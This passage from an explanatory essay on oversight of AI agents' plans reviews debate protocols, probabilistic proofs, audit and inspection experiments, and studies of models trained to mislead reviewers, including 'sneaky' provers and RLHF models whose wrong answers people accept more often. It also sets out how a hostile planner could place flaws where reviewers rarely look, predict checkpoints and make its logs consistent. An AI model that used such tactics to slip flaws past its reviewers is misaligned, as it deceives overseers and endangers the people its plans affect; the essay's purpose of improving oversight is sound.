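where n is the length of the question, and it may consult the prover at each operation. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and more than 10^180 for 200. The prover must therefore split its claim into only a few parts at a time. If the hospital's plan is split in half eight times, the honest reward is 1/512, and keeping η to one percent of that makes the factor 1/η² about 2.6 billion. These figures show how much computing is enough, not how much is necessary, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a cheaper estimator is possible.

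The proof also doesn't give developers a practical way to build the estimator. Its construction starts with equal probabilities. If a test that uses the prover's own abilities can distinguish them from the truth, the probabilities are corrected, and this repeats until no such test remains. The number of corrections is limited, so the finished estimator is fairly small. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody knows, so a developer has to hope that training finds an estimator that is about as good.

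The second theorem, about the outcome of successful training, assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then gives nearly the best response to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). At every such equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. Of the 5ε, 2ε allows for questions on which the honest prover's assumptions fail, ε for the estimator's margin η, and 2ε for strategies that are only nearly the best.

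With ε = 1 percent, the prover is right more than 95 percent of the time. This requires that the ability to answer every subclaim and the stability of the splits each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, which is one in 25,600 even with ρ = 4 and three levels. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a planner that is right about ordinary transfers can still be wrong about the one plan that permanently deletes the old records.

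### Random choice with calculated weights

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer procedure that gives a guarantee for each plan separately and in which the critic again chooses what to inspect. The plan's author splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates ρ for that split, and if it exceeds an agreed limit, the author loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with weights it calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d levels, a person judges the last claim.

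If the author's main answer is wrong, some of the author's answers about the subclaims must also be wrong, and the weights guarantee at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of those. Over d levels, the chance of catching the author is at least 1/ρ^d. The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues also show that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. This is a stronger result than the one for prover-estimator debate, which depends on the estimator finding the right response to a particular prover.

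Suppose the author says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers the author counts as supportive must then be miscounted, so the critic has at least a 25 percent chance of picking one of them. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, with ρ = 4, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. One debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false answer, so 191 debates are enough to expose it with 95 percent probability. But if the author says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one miscounted paper overturns the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

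For a plan that needs all of its 200 steps, the calculated weights are equal, and the procedure becomes random inspection. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do much better if its only information about the claims comes from the judge. With m judgements, the chance that such a procedure detects that an argument has become false is at most m/ρ^d. For 20 judgements and ρ = 200, that is 10 percent, the same as the best guarantee for finding a single placed flaw. For plans like the hospital's, debate can therefore beat random inspection only if the critic knows something about where the flaws are.

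### Probabilistically checkable proofs

This limit applies because the procedure can query a human judge but has no access to how the judge reaches an answer. Checkers can do far better in mathematics, where the rules are explicit. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that an author can rewrite any formal proof in a somewhat longer form so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof passes every time, but any attempted proof of a false claim fails at least a fixed share of the random checks, for example half. Twenty checks would then miss a false claim only about once in a million times, whereas 20 random inspections miss a single flaw in the hospital's plan 90 percent of the time.

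The rewriting makes every part of the proof depend on every other part. Suppose each of 200 steps is a number. Exactly one polynomial of degree 199 or less passes through 200 given points, so the author can treat the numbers as points on a curve and write down the curve's height at 20,000 places, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than 199 places, so changing a single step changes the text at more than 99 percent of the places. A checker who compared the two versions at one random place would almost certainly see the difference. This is the opposite of thin spreading, because one small error shows up almost everywhere. A complete proof of this type also needs tests to confirm that the text describes such a curve and that the steps obey the rules.

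Those tests require rules in the form of equations. Converting micrograms to milligrams is easy to write as an equation. But no equation determines whether an account should stay open after the move, so the proof can only record what a person would say about it. A dishonest planner could record "the reviewer would approve this" and rewrite that false statement perfectly. Every random check would pass, because the text is consistent. Someone would have to ask the reviewer about that particular step, which the rewriting does not help identify. The author must also finalize the text before the checks, as with any random inspection.

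Chen and colleagues make the same point about classical interactive proofs, in which a checker questions one untrusted prover. These proofs assume a full mathematical description of the computation, so they don't carry over to tasks that involve human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no general method can fill this gap. If the outcome depends on every human answer being right, the checker must verify every answer.

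Chen and colleagues need no second debater when the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small share ε of the human answers is wrong. The number of spot checks the checker needs then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. They consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and an important result shouldn't depend on a few of their answers. When a result does depend on a few answers, they suggest rephrasing the question or taking a majority vote among several people. Both help make each answer more reliable, but the plan as a whole still isn't robust, because the patients' safety depends on the step that transfers medication lists however many people approve it.

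### Tests with language models

The proofs don't show whether real training would find the strategies they describe. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate. They used small versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, with one, three and eight billion parameters. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training but the prover only in every fifth, to give the estimator time to respond to each new strategy.

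Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50 percent. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds and did no better.

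Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a structural mismatch between its incentives and the way language models learn, not just the models' size. That conclusion seems too strong. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, and the researchers list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of using the game's own rewards. The experiment does show that the procedure can fail without any attempt at deception.

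Other recent experiments study plain debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two models defend opposing statements for three rounds before a judge decides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects in a detective story. Neither format has a prover that splits its claim or an estimator that bets on the parts, so these experiments test how well judges resist persuasion, not whether the proven guarantees hold in practice.

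A direct test would give the debaters arguments known to contain a flaw that neither side can locate. Guan and Hou didn't include any such arguments, and they recommend trying this only after the models have learned to debate ordinary questions reliably.

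## Experiments on where reviewers look

The calculations for the hospital's plan assumed that reviewers who rely on judgement inspect only the steps that look risky, and that a hostile planner notices this and puts its flaw in a routine step. Accounting researchers have tested both assumptions with people who play auditors and managers. The experiments involve no AI systems, but a company's accounts resemble the steps of a plan. An auditor can't examine every account closely, honest mistakes are more common in some accounts than in others, and a manager who wants to falsify a balance can choose the account.

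### Bowlin's audit game

Risk-based auditing means putting more effort into the accounts most likely to contain errors. This is sensible if errors are accidental, but a manager who knows the method can falsify an account that auditors consider safe. *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk* (Bowlin, 2011) tested whether auditors anticipate this, using a simplified audit game in the laboratory. Participants playing auditors divided their resources among several accounts with different risks of honest error. Participants playing managers could deliberately misstate, or "override," an account.

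The auditors concentrated on accounts with a high risk of honest error and neglected those that seemed safe. The managers exploited this by overriding the low-risk accounts more often than the high-risk ones. The hospital's reviewer who opened only risky-looking steps similarly left the other steps exposed to deliberate flaws.

Bowlin also asked some auditors to predict what managers expected them to do and how managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, reports that they used more resources overall and that almost all of the increase went to low-risk accounts. The extra effort therefore came from resources that other auditors had left unspent, rather than from neglecting the high-risk accounts. Auditors with larger budgets also used more resources,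 but the relative effect of the question persisted regardless of budget.

Adding inspections avoids the trade-off that a fixed number creates. Suppose the hospital's reviewer opens the same 20 risky-looking steps and then ten random routine ones. The extra inspections raise the chance of finding a single accidental flaw only from 40 to 41 percent, but they raise the chance of finding a flaw deliberately placed in a routine step from zero to about 6 percent.

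This is good evidence that people following ordinary risk-based habits leave a gap that an opponent can find, but weaker evidence that one question closes it. More effort on low-risk accounts won't necessarily uncover more misstatements, because managers who expect the change can go back to misstating the high-risk accounts. The game was also stylized, and practising auditors may behave differently.

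### Later audit experiments

The 2015 conference paper *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud* suggests why the auditors overlooked the opponent. When accounts differed in their risk of honest error, auditors used that difference as a rule of thumb for dividing their effort and paid little attention to the managers' incentives. When all accounts had the same risk of honest error, auditors responded more to strategic information, such as the penalty a manager would face if caught.

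If plan reviewers behave the same way, a planning tool that labels some steps "high risk" could make them think less about who might want to hide something, though the labels would still help with accidental flaws. Reviewers could perhaps get both benefits by saving some inspections for a second pass with the labels off, but the paper doesn't test this.

Even the auditors who considered incentives worked harder when managers faced large penalties than when penalties were modest. Game theory predicts the opposite, because a manager with more to lose needs less watching. In the solver-auditor model of Agarwal and colleagues, doubling the solver's loss halved the audit rate. People may take a heavy penalty as a sign that the matter is serious and check it more carefully. Telling reviewers to "think about incentives" probably isn't enough to make them inspect with the probabilities the theory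 recommends.

The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes another study, which examined how managers respond when they learn that auditors are thinking about them. The study distinguished three kinds of auditor. The first follows standard procedures, the second also considers how managers might manipulate the accounts, and the third anticipates how managers will react to the audit itself. Managers who heard that their auditors were of the second or third kind were less likely to commit fraud, but those who still did put more effort into concealing it.

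A reviewer may still gain from such an announcement, because a detection probability that is already small can't fall much further. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans contain a placed flaw and the review catches 10 percent of them, so nine flawed plans go ahead. If an announcement halves the number of flawed plans, and better concealment halves the detection probability to 5 percent, fewer than five go ahead. These figures are invented, and the university's account contains none. The managers also had a reason to fear discovery. An AI planner would react similarly only if discovery had bad consequences for it, such as its developer retiring it.

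Predictable inspection can also lower quality when nobody is trying to deceive the inspectors. Inspectors who check auditors' work may choose which audits to examine by how risky the client is. *Effects of risk-based inspections on auditor behavior* (2014), a dissertation, reports that such inspections increased auditors' effort more for high-risk clients than for low-risk ones, and that auditors' decisions about low-risk clients got worse. This resembles a selected flaw because the inspections rewarded care in some places more than in others, as the hospital's reviewers did when they always opened the switch-over and ignored the archive.

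### Fare inspectors with and without uniforms

The audit games took place in laboratories, where people play for small stakes and know that someone is studying them. Swiss regional buses offer a test outside the laboratory. Passengers board without showing a ticket, and inspectors, some in uniform and some in ordinary clothes, make random checks.

Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, analysed 178,686 inspection records from PostAuto, Switzerland's largest regional bus operator. They estimate that wearing a uniform instead of plain clothes reduces the number of fare evaders an inspector catches by 0.156 an hour, or about 26 percent of the average of about 0.6 an hour.

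PostAuto didn't assign uniforms at random, so Wallimann and colleagues compared inspections on lines with similar passengers, residents and earlier inspection activity, and assumed that the choice of clothing was otherwise as good as random. If the company sent uniformed staff to lines with fewer evaders for reasons missing from the data, the estimate would be too large. The researchers also sorted the inspections into five groups and found an effect with the same sign in each, so a few unusual lines probably didn't produce it.

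Their method chose the kind of inspection expected to produce the most detections per hour, and it recommended plain clothes in 91.8 percent of contexts. That doesn't make uniforms a mistake. Wallimann and colleagues interpret the lower detection rate in uniform as immediate deterrence, since passengers who see an inspector may decide to comply, in which case the company collects a fare instead of a fine. Other passengers may avoid the inspector. Wallimann and colleagues cite earlier work from Lyon which found that visible checks may underestimate fare evasion for this reason.

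An agent that behaves well throughout a plan because it expects inspection is complying, which is what the reviewer wants. An agent that corrects a step only when the reviewer clicks on it is avoiding, like a passenger who buys a ticket only after seeing an inspector. The bus data show how much visible inspection can change what inspectors find among ordinary people, and an avoiding agent could react more completely than any passenger. This is another reason to save the whole plan before the draw.

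### Choosing items without a pattern

Reviewers who agree that steps should be inspected at random may still prefer to pick the steps themselves, trying to follow no pattern. Auditors call this haphazard sampling and use it to imitate a random draw. The statistician W. Edwards Deming warned in 1954 that unintended preferences could make such samples unrepresentative. Some experts later recommended compensating by making the samples up to twice as large.

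Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001), in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*, tested whether larger samples reduce selection bias by having 142 participants pick haphazard samples from two populations. According to the researchers' own summary in the Journal of Accountancy, *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001), the participants were final-year accounting students and the populations were simulated, one of items in inventory bins and the other of vouchers. The students chose some items too often, and the size and location of the items influenced their choices. Larger samples reduced this bias only slightly in one population and made no statistically significant difference in the other.

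Bins and vouchers are physical objects, so a person might reach for whichever is nearest. A plan on a screen is more like a list. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three later experiments in which people picked entries from lists. Their samples again differed from random ones in several ways. The researchers had expected this because people try to save effort and to make the sample look varied, and because some entries look different from others.

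Trying to make a sample look varied is the least obvious of these. A reviewer who has just opened step 41 will probably feel that step 42 is a poor choice, although a random draw of 20 steps from 200 has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one neighbouring pair. If the reviewer avoids such pairs, an observant planner can learn that the step after an inspected one is safe from inspection.

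A biased sample lowers the guaranteed chance of inspecting a deliberately placed flaw, and making up for the bias with a larger sample takes many more inspections. Suppose a reviewer unknowingly picks each step in the first half of the hospital's plan twice as often as each step in the second half. With 20 inspections, each step in the second half has a 6.7 percent chance of being picked instead of 10 percent, and the reviewer would need 30 inspections to restore the 10 percent chance. If the reviewer never picks a certain kind of step, such as those with very short descriptions, even a much larger sample might not include one. Choosing steps with random numbers avoids the bias, takes seconds and needs no extra inspections.

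These sampling experiments show that people choose unevenly, but none included an opponent, so they don't show that anyone can exploit this unevenness. To do so, a planner would also need to know the particular reviewer's habits, which it could learn only from enough past reviews.

### The order in which reviewers read

Even a reviewer who opens every step doesn't read them all equally well. The best evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read a colleague's changes before adding them to a project. Common tools list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 sets of changes from 138 Java projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Files near the top of the list received more comments, even after the researchers accounted for the size of each change, the number of commenters and whether the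 file was a test.

Comments are a rough measure of attention, and files near the top might have needed more discussion. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 developers reviewed a change to five short files. Without telling the participants, the researchers put one defect in the first file and an unrelated defect in the last. For some participants, they swapped the two files by renaming them, so the list still looked alphabetical.

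One defect was in a discount rule. According to the comment above the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10 percent off, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program continue into the next case and charge British customers the wrong shipping cost. Participants' odds of finding the discount error were 64 percent lower when its file came last, but position made no difference to whether they found the missing command. They also spent significantly different amounts of time with the first and last files on screen.

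Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 64 percent lower odds is not a 64 percent lower chance. If half of the reviewers would find the error in the first file, about 26 percent would find it in the last. If 80 percent would find it in the first, 59 percent would in the last. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) restates the result as bugs in the first file being 64 percent more likely to be detected. That is a different figure, and it leaves out the defect that position didn't affect.

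The experiment used only two defects, so it can't show why position mattered for one of them. A missing "break" stands out from the commands around it, but a reader notices the discount error only by comparing the code with its description. As people tire, they may give up that kind of comparison first. Many flaws in plans can be found only by making a similar comparison, including the account's missing end date.

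Rahman and colleagues looked for the same effect in 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects by checking which files later needed a bug fix. They found that 56.7 percent of files in first position did, compared with 61.5 percent of files in thirtieth position. The difference is small, and some of it may come from the size of the sets, since only those with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position. A file can also need a later fix for reasons that no reviewer could have noticed.

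The results on attention are probably more useful to someone reviewing a long plan. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, ten extra files would lower the odds by about 60 percent. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix, so a manager who sees many comments on a plan shouldn't assume that the review was thorough.

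Reading order can weaken random inspection too. Suppose the hospital's reviewer draws 20 random steps and reads them in the order of the plan. The reviewer recognises 90 percent of flaws in the first step, but this falls steadily to 50 percent in the last. A flaw near the end of the plan has a 10 percent chance of being inspected and little more than a 50 percent chance of being recognised if it is, so the reviewer finds it only about 5 percent of the time. If the reviewer shuffles the 20 steps first, a flaw anywhere in the plan has the average recognition rate of 70 percent, and the reviewer finds it 7 percent of the time.

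One drawback of shuffling is that it separates steps that explain each other. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2 percent considered alphabetical order the best, and many wanted tools to group related files together. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most problematic files first. Reviewers would then be most attentive where accidental flaws are likely, but they would read the routine files last, when attention is lowest. A reviewer could read the risky-looking steps in a helpful order, take a break, and then read the randomly drawn ones in random order.

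### People reviewing AI agents

The audit games involve a real opponent but no AI plan. In three studies of people supervising AI agents, participants reviewed the agents' plans or actions, but nobody had placed the errors to escape their attention.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, plausible-looking plans could mislead people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. The experiment also tested whether involving people more would help. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent acted, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, and others could do both or neither.

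Taking part in planning or execution improved the results, because participants corrected some of the imperfect plans and mistaken actions, but it did not make their trust more accurate. These participants also reported a high mental load and less confidence in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse. People can apparently fix parts of a plan and still misjudge the whole, which is a problem if a hospital asks the reviewer only for a final yes or no.

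In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched how people look for an agent's mistakes. Eight participants each supervised five tasks, including booking a trip, filling an online shopping cart and playing a cooking video game. They checked every step of one practice task, but after that they checked only at the end. They usually compared the final screen with what they had wanted and, if it looked wrong, went back to the beginning and read through the steps until they found the first error.

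People therefore opened the steps only if the outcome looked wrong. A flaw that leaves the final screen unchanged, like the hospital's forgotten account, would never prompt them to do so. In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear whether choosing a slightly more expensive but better connected hotel was a mistake. The other three were in the cooking game. Participants saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original error because they expected the agent to correct itself.

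The agents' most frequent error was a mismatch between what they reported and what they did. In one case, the agent logged a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. Someone who read only the log would have missed the error. The mistake was accidental, but it is a good reason to open a step instead of trusting its description, and to check it against evidence the agent didn't write.

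Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was unattractive too. One said that if they had to do that, "I'd rather do it myself". Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that chooses when to interrupt the user. It estimates how long it will take to confirm a result, search for an error and redo the work, then picks the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, all ten succeed only 35 percent of the time, so a user who waits until the end will usually have to search the whole run. A check after step five passes 59 percent of the time, and if it fails, the user has at most five steps to search.

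The researchers tested these checkpoints with 48 people on shopping, image editing and the cooking game. The errors came from real agent failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks reduced completion time by 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. These figures don't measure how many errors people caught.

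The model is reasonable for the accidental errors it was designed for, but it would be risky with a hostile planner. It assumes that an early mistake makes every later state wrong, so the user can see the failure at the next checkpoint. When the user approves a checkpoint, the model treats all the earlier steps as correct. If the hospital's reviewer approved step 60 because the medication lists looked right, the software would count an unlimited account created in step 45 as checked, although nobody had opened that step. The model also chooses checkpoints from estimates of each step's reliability, so a planner with the same estimates could predict where they will be.

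In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their program Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a finished task into a diagram. Its boxes and arrows show what the agent did and how information passed from one operation to the next. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed tasks that contained errors, some caused by the prompt and some by the agent. They understood the tasks better and detected more errors with the diagram than with only the prompt-based record.

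The diagram encouraged people to examine how the agent had worked as well as its output, where some of the errors were difficult or impossible to see. But participants succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. This may explain why the clear, numbered plans in the experiment by He and colleagues did so little to make trust more accurate. Participants in that experiment judged a plan before it was carried out, so they had no output or record of actions to compare it with.

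Cross-checking depends on the sources being independent. An agent that makes an honest mistake will often leave a contradiction between its log, its files and the screen, because it has no reason to make them agree. An agent that placed the flaw deliberately could make its plan, log and summary consistent. Wu and colleagues' participants didn't face such an agent, so cross-checking may help less against a deliberate flaw than it helped them, unless some of the evidence comes from a system the agent can't alter.

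None of the experiments described here gives people an AI plan to review while a real opponent decides where to put the flaw. Such an experiment could reuse the audit game, with steps of a plan in place of accounts and a planner that sees which steps reviewers opened in earlier rounds. If the plan had 200 steps with one placed flaw, and reviewers inspected 20 steps, random choice would find the flaw at most 10 percent of the time. If people's own choices found it 5 percent of the time, researchers would need about 430 reviews under each method for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With a shorter plan, where random choice found the flaw 40 percent of the time and people's own choices found it 20 percent of the time, about 80 reviews under each method would be enough.

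## Experiments comparing deliberate with natural flaws

The chance q that a reviewer recognises a flaw in a step they open may be lower for deliberate flaws than for accidental ones. Researchers can test this by showing reviewers steps that contain each kind of flaw, so that the reviewers' choice of steps doesn't affect the result.

Comparing deliberate with natural flaws is hard because researchers need to know how many of each kind the reviewers missed. Whoever inserts a deliberate flaw can record it, but researchers usually know about a natural flaw only because somebody has already found it. The natural flaws that have been found are probably easier to find than the rest.

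### Misleading summaries and inserted bugs

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. A language model wrote some of the summaries. For the rest, a person wrote an honest summary and then a misleading one, with a serious flaw that readers would need a long time to notice. Some reviewers worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms from an AI model. The three kinds of summary, each reviewed with and without the AI criticisms, made six conditions, and for each question a different reviewer worked in each condition.

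Reviewers working alone found the intended flaw in 27 percent of the misleading summaries, and those with AI help found it in 45 percent, each with a standard error of five percentage points. The reviewers had no time limit and their whole task was to find faults, but they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed.

Nobody can calculate the same percentage for the natural flaws, because nobody had a complete list of them, but a rough comparison is possible. Reviewers working alone criticised 54 percent of the model's summaries, and reviewers with AI help criticised 78 percent. If 78 percent were the true share of faulty summaries, reviewers working alone would have noticed something wrong in 69 percent of those. That is far above the 27 percent for deliberate flaws, but any fault in a model's summary counted, however small, while only the intended flaw counted in a misleading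 summary.

Two years later, another OpenAI team compared inserted and natural flaws more directly in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The team used two sets of programs written by ChatGPT. For one set, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and record them. The other set contained natural bugs that a reviewer had already pointed out during ChatGPT's ordinary training. Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

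The inserted bugs were more severe on average, yet the contractors' reviews of those programs more often left out a serious problem. The researchers had selected both sets of bugs in ways that favour this result, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that deliberate flaws are harder to recognise. Every natural bug was one that a person had already caught. The researchers asked the contractors who inserted bugs to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

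Using only natural bugs that an earlier reviewer caught can reverse a comparison with inserted bugs, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all natural bugs are easy, with a 90 percent chance of being recognised, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. A reviewer would recognise 50 percent of all natural bugs. But 90 percent of the bugs an earlier reviewer caught would be easy, so a second reviewer would recognise 82 percent of the caught bugs. If reviewers recognised 60 percent of the inserted bugs, these would look harder than the caught natural bugs even though they were easier than natural bugs overall.

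### Natural flaws that reviewers miss

McAleese and colleagues also have some evidence about natural flaws that nobody had caught. They ran their AI critic, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise answers, on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't programs. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism, and in 24 percent of cases the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticisms gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of the answers rated flawless. The two groups of answers differ because the critic selected the first, but much of the gap probably comes from natural flaws that people overlook without help.

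Another experiment used pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one correct and one wrong. The wrong solutions contained the model's own mistakes rather than inserted bugs. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the AI critic didn't help significantly, although it had caught many more inserted bugs than people had.

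The inserted bugs were therefore harder to find than the natural bugs that people catch, but not necessarily harder than the ones they miss. A reviewer should worry most about the missed natural bugs, because they are still in the plan when the hospital carries it out.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that a model can sometimes detect that an answer is flawed without being able to identify the flaw. McAleese and colleagues later found that critic models can also identify a flaw when a model trained to detect flaws misses it. They trained separate models to judge whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. A hospital using AI help would therefore do better to ask both whether a step looks wrong and what is wrong with it.

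### Solutions from a model trained to mislead

People have limited time and imagination for inserting flaws, so a model trained to insert them might produce flaws that are harder to recognise. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such a model at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier accepts, provided they are correct when it plays its "helpful" role and wrong when it plays its "sneaky" role. The researchers then train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, and repeat the process.

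Sneaky solutions from the early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with an error in one place. In one example, the prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so two flatmates paid for four gallons of paint instead of three. When a flaw is concentrated in one step instead of spread thinly over many, random inspection of a long plan would rarely reach it.

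Kirchner and colleagues report that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on. The evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute per solution, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the drop in accuracy, and practice could have hidden part of a real drop. The abstract mentions the decline without warning that the pilot is potentially flawed.

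The main study was much larger, with 75 people and 15,983 judgements, but it left out the sneaky solutions. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. When the researchers instead rewarded a prover only for correct final answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately. Training can therefore make a reviewer's task harder even when it doesn't reward persuasion.

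The helpful prover was easier to check but solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second translate the solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check. The paper proves that the equilibria of this game correspond exactly to translators that are faithful and checkable. However, the evidence that people struggle with deliberately misleading solutions still comes from the pilot.

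### Wrong answers that survive human approval

The evidence is better for selected flaws. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the language model to score highly with the reward model.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what this does to reviewers. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run and test. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

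The researchers used two kinds of human ratings for the reading task. They had too few ratings of programs, so they instead rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests. They chose this reward because reviewers in a trial had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
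|---|---|---|
| Reading, with ratings of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with general ratings from chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These percentages cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share of correct answers barely rose.

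This is close to the comparison that wasn't possible in the experiments with inserted flaws. Each question had a known correct answer and each program had a full set of tests, so the researchers could count every wrong answer, including those no reviewer noticed. The model's mistakes before training serve as a baseline because they hadn't yet gone through this selection.

The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra errors. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of reviewers, depending on the version of the experiment, so a few gullible people can't explain the result either. When the researchers rewarded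 the model for true correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The flawed training signal is therefore the most likely cause.

The trained programming model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers tend to look for first. The hospital's agent would do the same if its training had corrected the switch-over steps and ignored the archive. Reviewers of the programs became less likely to reject a wrong answer, with the chance falling from about 70 to 52 percent. If q for the hospital's plan fell by the same amount, a reviewer who opened 20 random steps would find a single flaw 5.2 percent of the time instead of 7.0 percent, and would have to open 27 steps to get back to about 7 percent.

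The exact figures shouldn't be applied to the hospital, though. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now old, and the reviewers had little time and judged each answer only as a whole. The programming result also depends on how well two simple tests stand in for human approval, but the tests agreed with reviewers' judgements almost as well as reviewers agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

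Selecting solutions for approval doesn't always make them harder to review. The helpful solutions that Kirchner and colleagues studied also had to win approval, and people found them easier to judge over time. But the researchers knew the correct answers and kept retraining the verifier on solutions that had fooled earlier versions. When they rewarded the prover only for acceptance, the result depended on the verifier's size, measured by training computation. In the early rounds, a prover trained against a verifier a thousandth of its size could end up wrong more than 80 percent of the time. After the first round, the prover could no longer fool a verifier a hundredth of its size, at least within the training time allowed.

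The developer of the hospital's agent could reduce this kind of selection by having experts check randomly chosen steps during training, including steps in the archive. This would work only if the experts recognised the flaws. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers saw whole answers and still approved many wrong ones.

### Whether inserted flaws resemble real ones

Researchers often test a flaw-finding method on flaws they have inserted, because they then know what it should find. Wen and colleagues tested how well such results carry over to natural flaws, using a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. In other researchers' tests, the method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, with an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen flawed item as more suspicious than a randomly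 chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) On the models trained with ordinary rewards, an improved version of the method did little better than guesswork. Success at detecting deliberate flaws therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will detect selected flaws.

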